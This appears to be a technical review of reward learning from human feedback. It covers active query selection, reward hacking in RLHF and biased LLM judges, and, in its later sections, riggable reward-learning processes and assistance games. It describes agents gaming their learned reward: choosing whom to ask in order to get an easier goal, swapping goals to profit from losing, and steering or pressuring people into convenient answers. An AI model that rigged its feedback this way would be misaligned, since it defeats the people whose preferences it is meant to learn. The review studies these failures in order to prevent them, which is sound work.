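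Training a reward model takes surprisingly few human judgements. With 700 comparisons from a person, agents performed nearly as well as with ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Results on Atari games, from 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed. On a few tasks, people's judgements worked better than the true reward. In the driving game Enduro, for example, people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, which helped because the agent rarely passed one by chance.

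Christiano and colleagues chose the questions by training several reward models on different samples of the comparisons. They drew many pairs of clips and asked the person to compare the pairs on which the models disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation to a question's value, and in some tasks the method did worse than picking pairs at random.

Disagreement between reward models is also a poor detector of reward hacking, because models trained on much the same data can easily share a mistake. In the example with the 1 percent situation, if every reward model in the group scores that situation 1, they don't disagree, so the agent never asks about the one case that matters.

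Asking questions throughout training mattered more than choosing them cleverly. In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected every comparison at the beginning of training, and the resulting reward models performed poorly. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so the same volley continued indefinitely. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward, because the early comparisons didn't show the kind of play the agent later reached. The researchers concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training.

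The researchers' own schedule halved the rate of questions each time the number of training steps doubled, so each doubling added roughly the same number of new comparisons. This saves labour, but it makes questions least frequent late in training, when the policy may have the most practice at exploiting the reward model.

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study a similar loop. In each round, their algorithm draws a reward function at random from those that fit the comparisons so far, trains a policy for it, and asks a person to compare one attempt by this policy with one by the previous policy. They prove that total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds should halve the average regret per round. A second version collects attempts in batches and asks only about the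 most informative pairs.

This guarantee is about true return, so it is more useful here than one about average prediction error. But it holds only if the true reward is a weighted sum of features that the algorithm already has. If the office gridworld's features left out broken decorations, the learned reward could not represent them, however many comparisons the algorithm used. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also point out that learning from a fixed dataset doesn't remove the need to explore, since someone still has to collect sufficiently varied data.

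### Asking about behaviour that never happened

In all these methods the agent has to do something before a person can judge it. That is cheap in Pong and expensive in a car. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, let the agent ask about imagined behaviour instead. Their method, *reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization* (ReQueST), starts by learning what can happen in the environment. A *trajectory* τ is a sequence of states and actions, and the trajectory model estimates how plausible one is:

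$$p(\tau) \propto p(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The model computes the probability of a sequence of states by multiplying the probability of the starting state by the probability of each step that follows. In the experiments, its training data came mostly from random actions. When the states are images, another network compresses them into a short list of numbers, so that a program can search through possible images by changing those numbers.

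The reward model classifies each move as good, neutral or unsafe, and each class has a fixed reward. In the navigation test, these rewards were 1, 0 and −10. Four networks classify each move, and the method averages their outputs.

An *acquisition function* *J*(τ) measures how useful it would be to have a person label a trajectory. Ideally it would measure how much better the finished agent would perform after the answer. Nobody can compute that in a realistic environment, so Reddy and colleagues use four substitutes. The last column shows where the searches led in a navigation task with a goal and a trap, once the reward model had received some labels:

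| Acquisition function | What it searches for | What the answer can add | Where the questions clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *J*<sub>u</sub>, uncertainty | Moves on which the four networks disagree | A label likely to change the predictions | Edges of the goal and the trap |
| *J*<sub>+</sub>, high predicted reward | Behaviour the reward model scores highly | Correction of undeserved high scores | Inside the goal |
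| *J*<sub>−</sub>, low predicted reward | Behaviour the reward model scores as bad | More examples of unsafe states | Inside the trap |
| *J*<sub>n</sub>, novelty | States far from those already labelled | More varied data | Corners of the map |

The uncertainty function measures the average KL divergence between each network's prediction and the group's. With two classes, if one network gives a move a 90 percent chance of being good and another gives it 10 percent, the result is 0.37. If both give it 50 percent, the result is 0, even though both predictions are uncertain. Novelty helps early on, before the networks' disagreement is a reliable signal.

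A search that maximised *J* alone might produce nonsense, such as a car in two places at once. ReQueST therefore looks for the trajectory that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where λ now sets the price of an implausible trajectory. Suppose an ordinary drive has *J* = 2 and log *p* = −5, while a strange one has *J* = 5 and log *p* = −20. With λ = 0.1 the totals are 1.5 and 3, so the person sees the strange drive. With λ = 0.3 they are 0.5 and −1, and the person sees the ordinary one. The search follows gradients through the reward model and the trajectory model, much as an image generator can follow the gradient of its reward model.

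The loop starts with a few imperfect demonstrations that the user has labelled. ReQueST then produces one trajectory for each acquisition function, the user labels every move in each trajectory, and the four networks train again on all the labels so far. This repeats until the user is satisfied with the reward model. An agent uses the reward model only after that, planning with the trajectory model and choosing the actions with the highest predicted reward.

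### Finding the hack before the agent does

The search for high predicted reward looks for the same behaviour that the finished agent would pursue. If the reward model overrates some behaviour, the search can find it while it is still hypothetical. The user then labels it correctly, and the next reward model gives it a lower score. In the example with the 1 percent situation, the first successful search would return that situation. Its share of the data would then rise, which would lower *C* where the policy would have gone.

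This happened in the navigation test. The demonstrations led from neutral ground up and to the right, into the goal. The first reward model extrapolated from them and predicted high reward even further up and to the right, in the direction of the trap. The first searches for high reward went to the top right corner. The simulated user labelled those positions neutral, and later searches moved to the goal.

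This search exposes only behaviour that the reward model overrates. If the model underrates something valuable, neither the search nor the agent will try it, which is one reason to use the other acquisition functions. The search can also miss a hack, and it cannot find one that the trajectory model is unable to represent.

Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two methods that generate questions by acting in the real training environment. One follows the current reward model, as in Christiano and colleagues' method, and the other acts at random. In the navigation task, the agent started in one corner during training and in the opposite corner, next to the trap, during the test. ReQueST's reward model detected every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one. The other methods' reward models detected none, and their agents had a failure rate of 75 percent. By the end, ReQueST's reward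 model also had a low false-positive rate, meaning it rarely labelled neutral or unsafe states as good, while the other two methods did significantly worse on this measure.

The test strongly favoured ReQueST. Agents that started far from the trap almost never reached it, so the other methods could not ask about it, while ReQueST could ask about any position on the map. When the test started in the same place as training, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes did worse. A simpler method that asked about random positions also learned the navigation task, though more slowly. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from being free to ask about anything, and the acquisition functions seem to make learning faster.

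The best price for implausible trajectories, and the most useful acquisition function, changed with the task:

| Task | Difference between training and test | Best λ | Acquisition function whose removal hurt most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying handwritten digits | Trained on 5 to 9, tested on 0 to 4 | An intermediate value | Uncertainty |
| 2D navigation | Opposite starting corners | 0 | Uncertainty |
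| Car racing from images | None | ∞ | Low predicted reward |

In the racing game, λ = ∞ means every imagined drive obeys the learned dynamics. Without that restriction, the drives were hard to interpret. In the navigation task, Reddy and colleagues tested only λ = 0 and λ = ∞, and had designed the task so that λ = 0 should perform better.

In the navigation task, removing the search for high predicted reward did not hurt accuracy, which is some evidence against the claim that this search is what prevents reward hacking. However, accuracy was averaged over positions spread evenly across the map, and such an average can easily hide a small region where the predicted reward is too high. A fairer test would count how often the trained agents ended up in such regions with and without the search.

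All of these results come from three random seeds and simulated users, who answered using the true reward or, for the digits, an expert classifier. Behaviour that wrongly gets a high predicted reward might also fool a real user, as the simulated hand fooled the judge who watched it through a camera. The search for high predicted reward would then find the hack, but the user would approve it.

An agent can also choose questions that resolve a particular ambiguity. *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues, 2022) starts from one demonstration in which somebody arranges a few shapes. The demonstration fits more than one goal, such as putting the triangle to the left of the circle or just putting it close to the square. The method proposes a new reward function, constructs an arrangement that the new and current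 functions score differently, and asks whether that arrangement is acceptable. Netanyahu and colleagues tested the method with both human subjects and simulated users, and it needed fewer questions than earlier methods. A hack can go unnoticed when two reward functions agree on every demonstration, so a question that separates them is especially useful.

### Which pairs of answers to label

For language models, a question is usually a pair of answers to one prompt, and a person or another language model picks the better one. Work from 2025 and 2026 gives three different recommendations about which pairs to choose.

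*Reviving The Classics* (2025) recommends pairs that cover a wide range of answers and have moderate differences in reward. It chooses them by *Fisher information*, which measures how precisely a label would pin down the reward model's weights. Suppose the reward depends on one feature with a weight of 1, and two answers differ by *x* on that feature. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance *p* of preferring the first answer is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and the information in the label is *x*²*p*(1 − *p*):

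| Difference *x* | Chance of preferring the first answer | Information in one label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.09 |

Comparing two answers with the same feature value gives no information about that feature's weight. If the values differ greatly, the result is almost certain in advance, so the comparison adds little. The most informative difference is in between, at about 2.4.

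Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, prefer to request labels for pairs of answers that are nearly tied. They want the reward model to rank each pair correctly, so they consider where the range of plausible reward differences lies as well as how wide it is. If the range for a pair runs from 0.5 to 3.5, the first answer is better throughout, and a label is unlikely to change the ranking. A range from −0.2 to 0.4 is narrower but includes zero, so either answer could be better. Zhao and Jun prove that the number of labels their method needs adapts to the difficulty of the particular ranking problem. On real preference data, their method beat earlier ones both in reward-model accuracy and when the reward model picked the best of several answers.

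Some hacks also begin with near-ties. In Gans's example with three answers, the worst answer outscored the best by only 0.02. A rule that selects near-ties would choose this pair over the best and second-best answers, whose scores differed by 0.14. A person would usually prefer the best answer, and that label would move the scores in the right direction. Random sampling from the starting model would produce this pair only about once in 50 draws. However, the rule can select the pair only if the worst answer is in the pool.

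Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, recommend large gaps. They generated answers from 30 language models, chose one pair for each prompt by various rules, and had a language model act as the judge. They then used the labels to train a language model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The gains below are over the same base model, on benchmarks of mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general preference, and on a benchmark for reward models:

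| Rule | Pair it chooses | Mean gain, language model | Gain, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two answers | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | The most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two answers that might each be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DeltaQwen | One answer from a small model, one from a large model | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| DRTS | A likely best answer and a likely worst one | 0.127 | 0.312 |
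| DeltaUCB | The largest plausible gap | 0.120 | 0.339 |

The last two rules are new. With them, 5,000 to 10,000 labelled pairs produced better language models than 60,000 random pairs, but reward models needed about 40,000. DeltaQwen needs no labels, because it assumes the large model's answer is better. However, its reward model was by far the worst, and its advantage disappeared with other training methods.

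The standard rules for finding the best answer did worse than random choice at improving the language model, because they tend to compare two strong answers, which gives a noisier training signal than comparing a strong answer with a weak one. Near-ties could still be best for correcting a ranking, even if large gaps are best for fine-tuning a language model.

The method saves labels, but Melikidze and colleagues acknowledge that generating answers from so many models takes a lot of computation. They name reward hacking as a risk because stronger reward models can lead to harder optimisation, though their main results are benchmark scores. Their rules send the judge answers that the reward model scores highly, much like ReQueST's search. However, those answers come from a fixed set of models, so they may not include the unusual answers that a heavily optimised policy would produce.

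### Win rates that rise while ability falls

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, came close to testing for reward hacking. They trained four language models, with up to 7 billion parameters, on pairs of the models' own current answers. One version of the training chose pairs at random. The other chose the prompts on which the model's answers varied most, then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. The researchers tracked how often the trained model beat its starting version according to a judge, and its accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

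With a weak reward model as judge, trained models often won more than 90 percent of comparisons while their benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. This is strong evidence that the judge's score had stopped tracking what the designers cared about. Benchmark accuracy isn't the true reward in harmlessness training, for example, but designers who want a harmless assistant still want it to be able to answer ordinary questions.

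Choosing the pairs did not reliably prevent this, nor did it consistently improve the win rate, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. The clearest exception was harmlessness training for Gemma-2B:

| Judge | Change in accuracy, random pairs | Change in accuracy, chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, a weak general reward model | −12.35 ± 14.08 | −0.39 ± 0.84 |
| Beaver, a safety reward model | −9.55 ± 15.90 | +0.06 ± 0.36 |

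The wide spreads show that some runs with random pairs collapsed and others were fine. Choosing pairs seems to have filtered out whatever caused the collapses. The gaps were much smaller for the two other models in this test. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, chosen pairs preserved accuracy better on harmlessness for every model, but random pairs won more comparisons, so selecting by win rate alone would have favored the version that lost more accuracy.

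Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, so their results aren't evidence against choosing near-ties or using DeltaUCB. They suggest that random pairs are hard to improve on because a language model's current answers are already varied and relevant. Choosing randomly from current answers also meets Christiano and colleagues' main requirement, that new questions follow the policy as it changes.

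### When the judge has a bias

A language model that replaces the human judge has its own biases, and the choice of questions can increase their effect. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens even when the judge looked fair beforehand. Suppose a judge is 10 percentage points too likely to choose the longer answer on programming questions, and 10 points too unlikely to choose it on cooking questions. If the test data contain equal numbers of both, the average bias is zero. But if the selection rule scores programming questions as more informative, and they make up 80 percent of the pairs it chooses, the average bias becomes 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10, or 6 points in favour of length, and the reward model learns to reward longer answers.

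The remedy uses some human labels to estimate people's preferences and the judge's bias together, and it chooses pairs that help tell the two apart. Suppose one feature, such as quality, drives human preferences and another, such as length, drives the judge's bias. If the correlation between them across the chosen pairs is ρ, then without human labels only a fraction 1 − ρ² of the apparent information is about human preferences. At a correlation of 0.9, that is 19 percent. A rule that ignores the bias would count all of it, and might choose only pairs where quality and length rise together. The method also gives more weight to the reward errors that would change the policy most.

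Du and colleagues tested their rule with 17 judges on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models' answers. It reduced an estimate of the policy's regret by 29.1 percent on average compared with a matching rule that ignored the judge's bias when choosing pairs. It also predicted human preferences better on new data. This advantage depends on a good description of the bias, which the method has to learn from earlier labels by people and judges. Du and colleagues show that errors in that description can make their rule worse than the one that ignores the bias.

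## Choosing whom to ask in order to get an easier reward

An agent that chooses its queries only to learn has no reason to prefer one answer over another. This is the case in ReQueST, where the queries end before any agent acts on the finished reward model. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it. The answer to a query then determines how much reward the agent can earn, so the agent has a reason to seek the answer that gives it the most reward. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) had already traced the problem to a conflict between learning future values and following current ones.

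### A child with two parents

The main example in the 2020 paper is a child who asks either the mother or the father which career to pursue and accepts the answer as final. The reward function for becoming a banker, *R*<sub>B</sub>, gives 10, while the one for becoming a doctor, *R*<sub>D</sub>, gives 1, so banking is the easier way to earn reward.

Suppose the child knows that the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor. Asking the mother then earns a reward of 10 and asking the father earns 1, so a child that maximises reward asks the mother. The choice of parent determines the career, and the child learns nothing from the answer because it already knew what the mother would say.

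This can happen even if the child is unsure what each parent will say. If the mother has an 80 percent chance of saying banker and the father a 30 percent chance, the expected rewards are 8.2 and 3.7, so the child would accept any penalty below 4.5 to ask the mother. The preference depends on the scales of the two reward functions. If both careers gave a reward of 10, the child would have no reason to prefer either parent. Designers could try to equalise the rewards in advance, but they would need to know how well the agent could do at every task it might learn about.

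### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable

Armstrong and colleagues define a *learning process* ρ as a rule that assigns a probability *P*(*R* | *h*, ρ) to each reward function *R*, given a complete history *h* of what the agent did and observed. The agent also has a prior ξ, its initial beliefs about which environment μ it is in. In the example, an environment is a pair of answers, with the mother's first: BB, BD, DB or DD.

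A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if some rule η assigns reward functions to environments in such a way that

$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

The agent's beliefs about its reward then come entirely from its beliefs about the environment. Its actions can reveal which environment it is in, but they can't change which reward function is correct there.

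A weaker condition concerns only averages. Write *e*<sub>ρ</sub>(*h*) for the average of the reward functions after history *h*, weighted by their probabilities. A learning process is *unriggable* if, from any partial history *h*<sub>m</sub>, the expected value of this average,

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h),$$

is the same for every policy π. If some policy changes it, the process is *riggable*. Honest inquiry always meets this condition. Somebody who thinks there is a 50 percent chance of rain can't expect that looking at the forecast will, on average, raise the figure to 80 percent.

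The child's learning process can belong to any of the three classes, depending on what the child believes about the parents:

| Belief about the parents | Expected reward function if the child asks the mother | If the child asks the father | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | ½*R*<sub>B</sub> + ½*R*<sub>D</sub> | ½*R*<sub>B</sub> + ½*R*<sub>D</sub> | Uninfluenceable |
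| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | ½*R*<sub>B</sub> + ½*R*<sub>D</sub> | ½*R*<sub>B</sub> + ½*R*<sub>D</sub> | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | *R*<sub>B</sub> | *R*<sub>D</sub> | Riggable |

If the parents always agree, the child has a fact to discover, and either parent can reveal it. There is no such fact if all four pairs of answers are possible. When the mother says banker, the child becomes certain of *R*<sub>B</sub>, although the environment could be BB or BD, so *R*<sub>B</sub> would have to be correct in BD. But when the father says doctor, the child becomes certain of *R*<sub>D</sub>, and the environment could again be BD. *R*<sub>B</sub> and *R*<sub>D</sub> can't both be correct in BD, so no rule η can reproduce the child's conclusions.

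### The chess player who swaps goals

An unriggable process stops the agent from making an easy reward function more likely, but the agent can still arrange for each reward function to turn up in the situation where it is easiest to satisfy.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that is about to play chess, with a coin flip deciding whether it plays white or black. Its reward function normally gives a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the flip, the agent can press a button that swaps the reward functions but not the sides. Each reward function has a probability of one half whether or not the agent presses the button, so the process is unriggable. But if the agent presses it, it gets its reward by losing. Against a strong opponent, it might win 30 percent of games when it tries to win and lose 99 percent when it tries to lose. Ignoring draws, pressing the button raises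 its expected reward from 0.3 to 0.99.

Rohin Shah describes a similar trick in issue 100 of the Alignment Newsletter (2020). A student who can manipulate her teacher gets early deadlines for easy projects and late ones for hard projects. The mix of early and late deadlines stays the same, but the student has less to do.

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For every unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, on a large enough set of possible environments, that gives the same average reward function after every history, so both processes lead to the same best behaviour.

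This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a matching process can use a reward function that no parent would mean. Suppose the child considers all four pairs of answers equally likely. One matching process makes the correct reward function 3/2 *R*<sub>B</sub> − 1/2 *R*<sub>D</sub> in BB, where both parents would say banker, and an even mix of *R*<sub>B</sub> and *R*<sub>D</sub> in BD. After the mother says banker, the child averages the two and gets exactly *R*<sub>B</sub>.

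The same construction works for the chess player if the enlarged set of environments treats the coin flip after a swap and the flip without one as separate coins. Losing on purpose is then the best behaviour under an uninfluenceable process. Shah likewise suspects that the student's trick could count as uninfluenceable, depending on how one formalises it. So an agent that can't influence its reward function may still be learning about the wrong facts, and designers have to check which facts it is learning about.

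### Giving up reward under every goal

Rigging can also make an agent do something that is worse for every goal it might have. To find the agent's best policy, Armstrong and colleagues score each complete history by the reward function that the agent has learned by the end of it:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R(h)$$

Take the child who knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, and add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother. The penalty applies under both reward functions:

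| Reward function | Child asks the mother | Child asks the father |
|---|---|---|
| Banker | 9 | 10 |
| Doctor | 0 | 1 |

In each row, the child gets more reward by asking the father. But the banker row applies if the child asks the mother, and the doctor row applies if it asks the father. The child therefore compares 9 for asking the mother with 1 for asking the father, so it asks the mother and accepts the penalty. It would accept any penalty below 9.

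A policy *sacrifices reward with certainty* if another policy is guaranteed to earn more under every reward function the process could produce. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never does this. The result still allows the chess player to lose deliberately, because any policy that earns more under one of its reward functions earns less under the other.

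The other theorem is that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another but keeps the link between answers and labels, so "banker" might stand for a different set of rewards. The proof takes the last point at which two actions lead to different average reward functions. It then assigns new rewards so that, as in the table, every reward function favours one action by 1, but the other action leads to the reward function that gives higher rewards.

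Some riggable processes waste no reward as they stand, which is consistent with the theorem. Without the penalty, for example, the child loses no reward by rigging the outcome. But designers who use a riggable process rely on its particular reward functions to keep the agent from wasting effort. Shah illustrates this waste with a student who should start her project today whatever the deadline, but spends the day persuading her teacher to extend it.

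*Reward function learning: the value function* uses a household robot to show an odd effect of scoring the history by the final reward function. The robot can cook two pizzas, worth 1 if its job is cooking, or wash off a mud splatter, worth 0.5 if its job is washing. Two levers set the job, and each turn subtracts 0.05. The best policy is to cook the pizzas first and then pull the lever that makes cooking the job, for a total of 0.8.

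Scoring each step by the reward function in force at the time is worse. The robot then sets its job to cooking, cooks, sets its job to washing, and washes, collecting both rewards for a total of 1.05. A third option, in which the robot ignores past rewards when it plans, makes it inconsistent, so it begins a plan that it later has no reason to finish. None of these formulas removes the incentive to pull the levers, because the robot can still set its own job.

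### Three failures in a small gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on the career example in a 4-by-3 gridworld. The father is one square west of the starting point, the mother two squares east, money one square north, and a stethoscope one square south. The money is worth 10 under *R*<sub>B</sub>, the stethoscope is worth 1 under *R*<sub>D</sub>, and every turn reduces the reward by 0.1. The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square, and the first answer determines the reward function. If it asks neither parent, each reward function keeps a probability of one half.

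The researchers treated the mother's answer as the correct one. They compared a standard agent, which accepts the first answer it gets, with a *counterfactual* agent, which always pursues the reward function that the mother would name. Both used tabular Q-learning, with 1,000 training runs for each set of beliefs. The nominal reward is what the standard agent expects under its own learning process, and the true reward uses the mother's answer:

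| Belief about the parents | Standard agent's best policy | Nominal reward | True reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs equally likely | Asks the father, then acts on his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
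| They agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father, then acts on his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The agent walks over to ask the mother even when it knows she will say "banker". Its learning process counts only answers it has received, so it needs five turns to do what the counterfactual agent does in one. This is a sacrifice with certainty, because walking straight to the money would be better under both reward functions.

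When both parents would say doctor, it doesn't matter which one the agent asks, but it can expect more reward by asking neither. Asking the father and then fetching the stethoscope would earn 0.7. Because the agent can predict the answer, it avoids asking, so the banker's reward still counts for half and the agent expects 4.9 for taking the money.

When all four pairs of answers are equally likely, the agent asks the father because he is closer. A quarter of the time both parents say banker, and the true reward is 9.7. A quarter of the time both say doctor, and it is 0.7. In the remaining half they disagree, and the agent fetches the wrong object and loses 0.3 for its three turns. The agent averages 2.45, while the counterfactual agent walks further to ask the mother and earns 5.0. Although this learning process is unriggable, the agent still loses about half the available reward by asking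 the closer parent.

These agents had only 36 states to learn about, twelve squares combined with three possible beliefs. The Q-learning results match what one can work out by hand, so they confirm that ordinary training finds policies this simple, but we can't infer from them how often larger systems would find these policies. The comparison also depends on treating the mother as correct. If the father's answers were the standard, the agent that asked him would earn 5.2 and the one that listened to the mother would earn only 2.25.

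### The answer the agent would have received

The counterfactual agent is an instance of a general method for making any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with a reward function written on a piece of paper in an envelope. If somebody wrote it an hour ago, the agent can only read it, but if somebody will write it an hour from now, the agent can write its own first. If the agent must instead maximise the reward function that somebody *would have* written in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on, forging the paper is useless, because a forgery contains no information about what that person would have written.

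Formally, the designers choose a default policy π and use the result that the original learning process would have given under that policy:

$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h, \rho)$$

In the gridworld, the default policy was to go east three times, which takes the agent to the mother and then into a wall. The counterfactual agent has to work out what it would have learned by following this policy, but it can use any evidence and doesn't have to follow it. When the parents always agree, the agent asks the father because his answer reveals what the mother would have said.

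The designers have to fix the default policy in advance, and a bad choice can lead to poor results, as the 2.25 for listening to the wrong parent shows. It can also make the agent ignore real corrections because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, the agent may disregard an update to its reward function that nobody would have made under the default policy. For example, a delivery robot might discover a shortcut through a flower bed, and its owner might object. If the default policy never uses the shortcut, it would never provoke the objection, so the robot may conclude that the objection doesn't count. Ignoring such objections is a problem because Christiano and colleagues found that reward models need feedback on the behaviour an agent learns later in training.

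Making a learning process unriggable also conflicts with letting people change it later. Armstrong and colleagues write that if people can modify a learning process at run time, it will almost certainly be riggable. An agent that can affect whether or how people change the process can affect the result. To prevent this, designers would have to settle a great deal before the agent starts, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which people can still change the learning process, but the agent plans as though the process will stay the same. The agent then has no reason to prevent a change or provoke one.

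Designers can also repair a riggable process by adding a correction to the learned reward function. If the default is to ask the mother, who will say banker, the correction for asking the father is *R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>D</sub>. Adding this to *R*<sub>D</sub> gives *R*<sub>B</sub>, so asking the father no longer changes the reward function. However, this method can produce strange mixtures. Suppose one action always leads to reward function *R*, and another leads to *R* or *R′* with equal chances. If the default is the first action, the corrected results of the second are 3/2 *R* − 1/2 *R′* and 1/2 *R* + 1/2 *R′*. These average to *R*, as they should, but the first penalises the agent for satisfying *R′*, a penalty that neither original result included.

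A little riggability may be acceptable in a process that people can correct. *Reward function learning: the value function* suggests trading a small amount of manipulation for a large amount of useful learning, and Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether "almost unriggable" processes exist that are easier to specify and modify. Such a process would be more useful to most designers than a perfectly unriggable one that they can't change.

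### Assistance games

Another approach is to treat the person's goal as fixed and unknown from the start. In an *assistance game*, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a human and a robot share one reward function, but only the human can see which one it is. *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines the game by a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a discount factor γ, and a set Θ of possible reward parameters. Chance fixes a parameter θ at the start, and the two players choose policies to maximise

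$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a^{H}_t, a^{R}_t;\, \theta)\right]$$

where *a<sup>H</sup>* and *a<sup>R</sup>* are the human's and the robot's actions. The robot starts with a prior over θ and updates it by watching the human.

The agent gains by asking when an answer could change what it does. In a version of the gridworld where both careers give a reward of 10 and the mother is right, an uncertain agent expects 4.9 if it guesses and 9.5 if it asks her first. Once it is 99 percent sure of the answer, it expects 9.8 from guessing, so it stops asking. It can't raise its expected reward by avoiding a question, because its reward depends on θ whether it asks or not.

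Shah illustrates the difference with a robot that has to find out whether Alice prefers apples or bananas, and that finds apples easier to grip. Its designers give it a fixed rule that if Alice eats an apple, she likes apples. Training the robot on the reward inferred with this rule teaches it to throw away the bananas. Alice then eats an apple, and the robot concludes that she has the preference it can satisfy most easily, whatever she actually prefers.

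A robot in an assistance game gets nothing out of this. Suppose it starts at 50 percent for each preference, and Alice picks her favourite 90 percent of the time when she has both. Seeing her pick an apple then raises the probability that she prefers apples to 90 percent. If the robot has thrown away the bananas, she will eat an apple whatever she prefers, and the probability stays at 50 percent. In general, for any policy π,

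$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi)\, P(\theta \mid h, \pi) = P(\theta)$$

so the robot can't choose a policy that makes a convenient θ more likely on average. It would also lose reward by throwing away the bananas if Alice turned out to prefer them. In Shah's view, the fault in the fixed rule is that training improves the robot's actions but not its interpretation of what Alice does. An assistance game trains both together.

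In practice, robots can learn to ask, at least on small tasks. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019), simulated assistants trained with a partner who knew the goal. When an assistant was unsure about an object, it moved into its partner's field of view and watched the reaction. Ten people then each played 20 games with a trained assistant and 20 without one, and they scored significantly higher with the assistant.

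Assistance games were hard to scale for years. Most earlier experiments had at most about ten possible reward parameters, while the environment in *AssistanceZero* has about 10<sup>400</sup>. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a repeated version of the game in which the human and the assistant learn separately. It measures regret against a fixed fraction of the reward that the best pair of policies would have earned.

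### What the robot has to assume about people

An assistance game removes rigging only if the robot interprets people correctly. The robot never observes θ, so, as Everitt and colleagues note, it can't learn from its own data how θ affects what people say and do. The designers have to specify this link, and they often assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better actions more often than worse ones. That assumption doesn't describe someone the robot has deceived or frightened. If the designers get the link wrong, the robot may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative or believe an answer it should have discounted.

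A robot that uses one consistent model for everything has some protection against deliberate rigging. If it knows that it pressured Alice into an answer, it should give the answer little weight, and if it doesn't know that pressure changes her answers, it has no reason to apply any. The danger arises when one part of the robot predicts Alice's choices better than another part interprets them. Ordinary reinforcement learning can easily produce this mismatch, because a policy can learn by trial and error that throwing away bananas increases its reward, while the rule for interpreting her choices stays as its designers wrote it.

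Armstrong's *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* (2020) goes further, arguing that choosing a prior is the easy part and that almost all the difficulty lies in the rule for updating it. Its companion, *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* (2020), gives the example of a man who keeps ordering Sichuan hot pot at the same restaurant and recommends it to his friends. This is good evidence that he likes the dish, unless he owes money to the mobster who owns the restaurant. Even if an AI recorded every visit, it would still need an assumption about how debt affects a diner's praise.

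The post also shows that rigging can return as part of the reward function itself. One possible θ is "make cake if the person says cake, and cause death if the person says death". If death is easier to produce, a perfectly Bayesian agent with this goal will try to get the person to say it. Designers can't exclude all goals that depend on what people say, because some of them are legitimate. For example, a surgeon should operate only with the patient's consent. A system that knows the operation would help then has a reason to obtain that consent, and whether this is a problem depends on how the system obtains it.

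People may also not know their own reward function, although the standard assistance game assumes that they do. Armstrong imagines an AI that predicts a person would refuse heroin if asked now, but would ask for more after being forced to take it. If the AI assumes that both reactions express one fixed and well-understood goal, it might infer that the person wants heroin whenever somebody has forced it on them. Forcing it on them then becomes a way to satisfy the inferred goal. The AI can draw this conclusion from its predictions alone, without giving anyone heroin.

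Banning all influence on people's tastes would go too far. A person who dislikes strawberries might come to love them after a few tries, and most people would accept an assistant that gently suggested trying some. To distinguish this from the heroin case, the AI needs a standard for acceptable persuasion, which the game doesn't provide. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question the wider assumption that preferences adequately represent human values.

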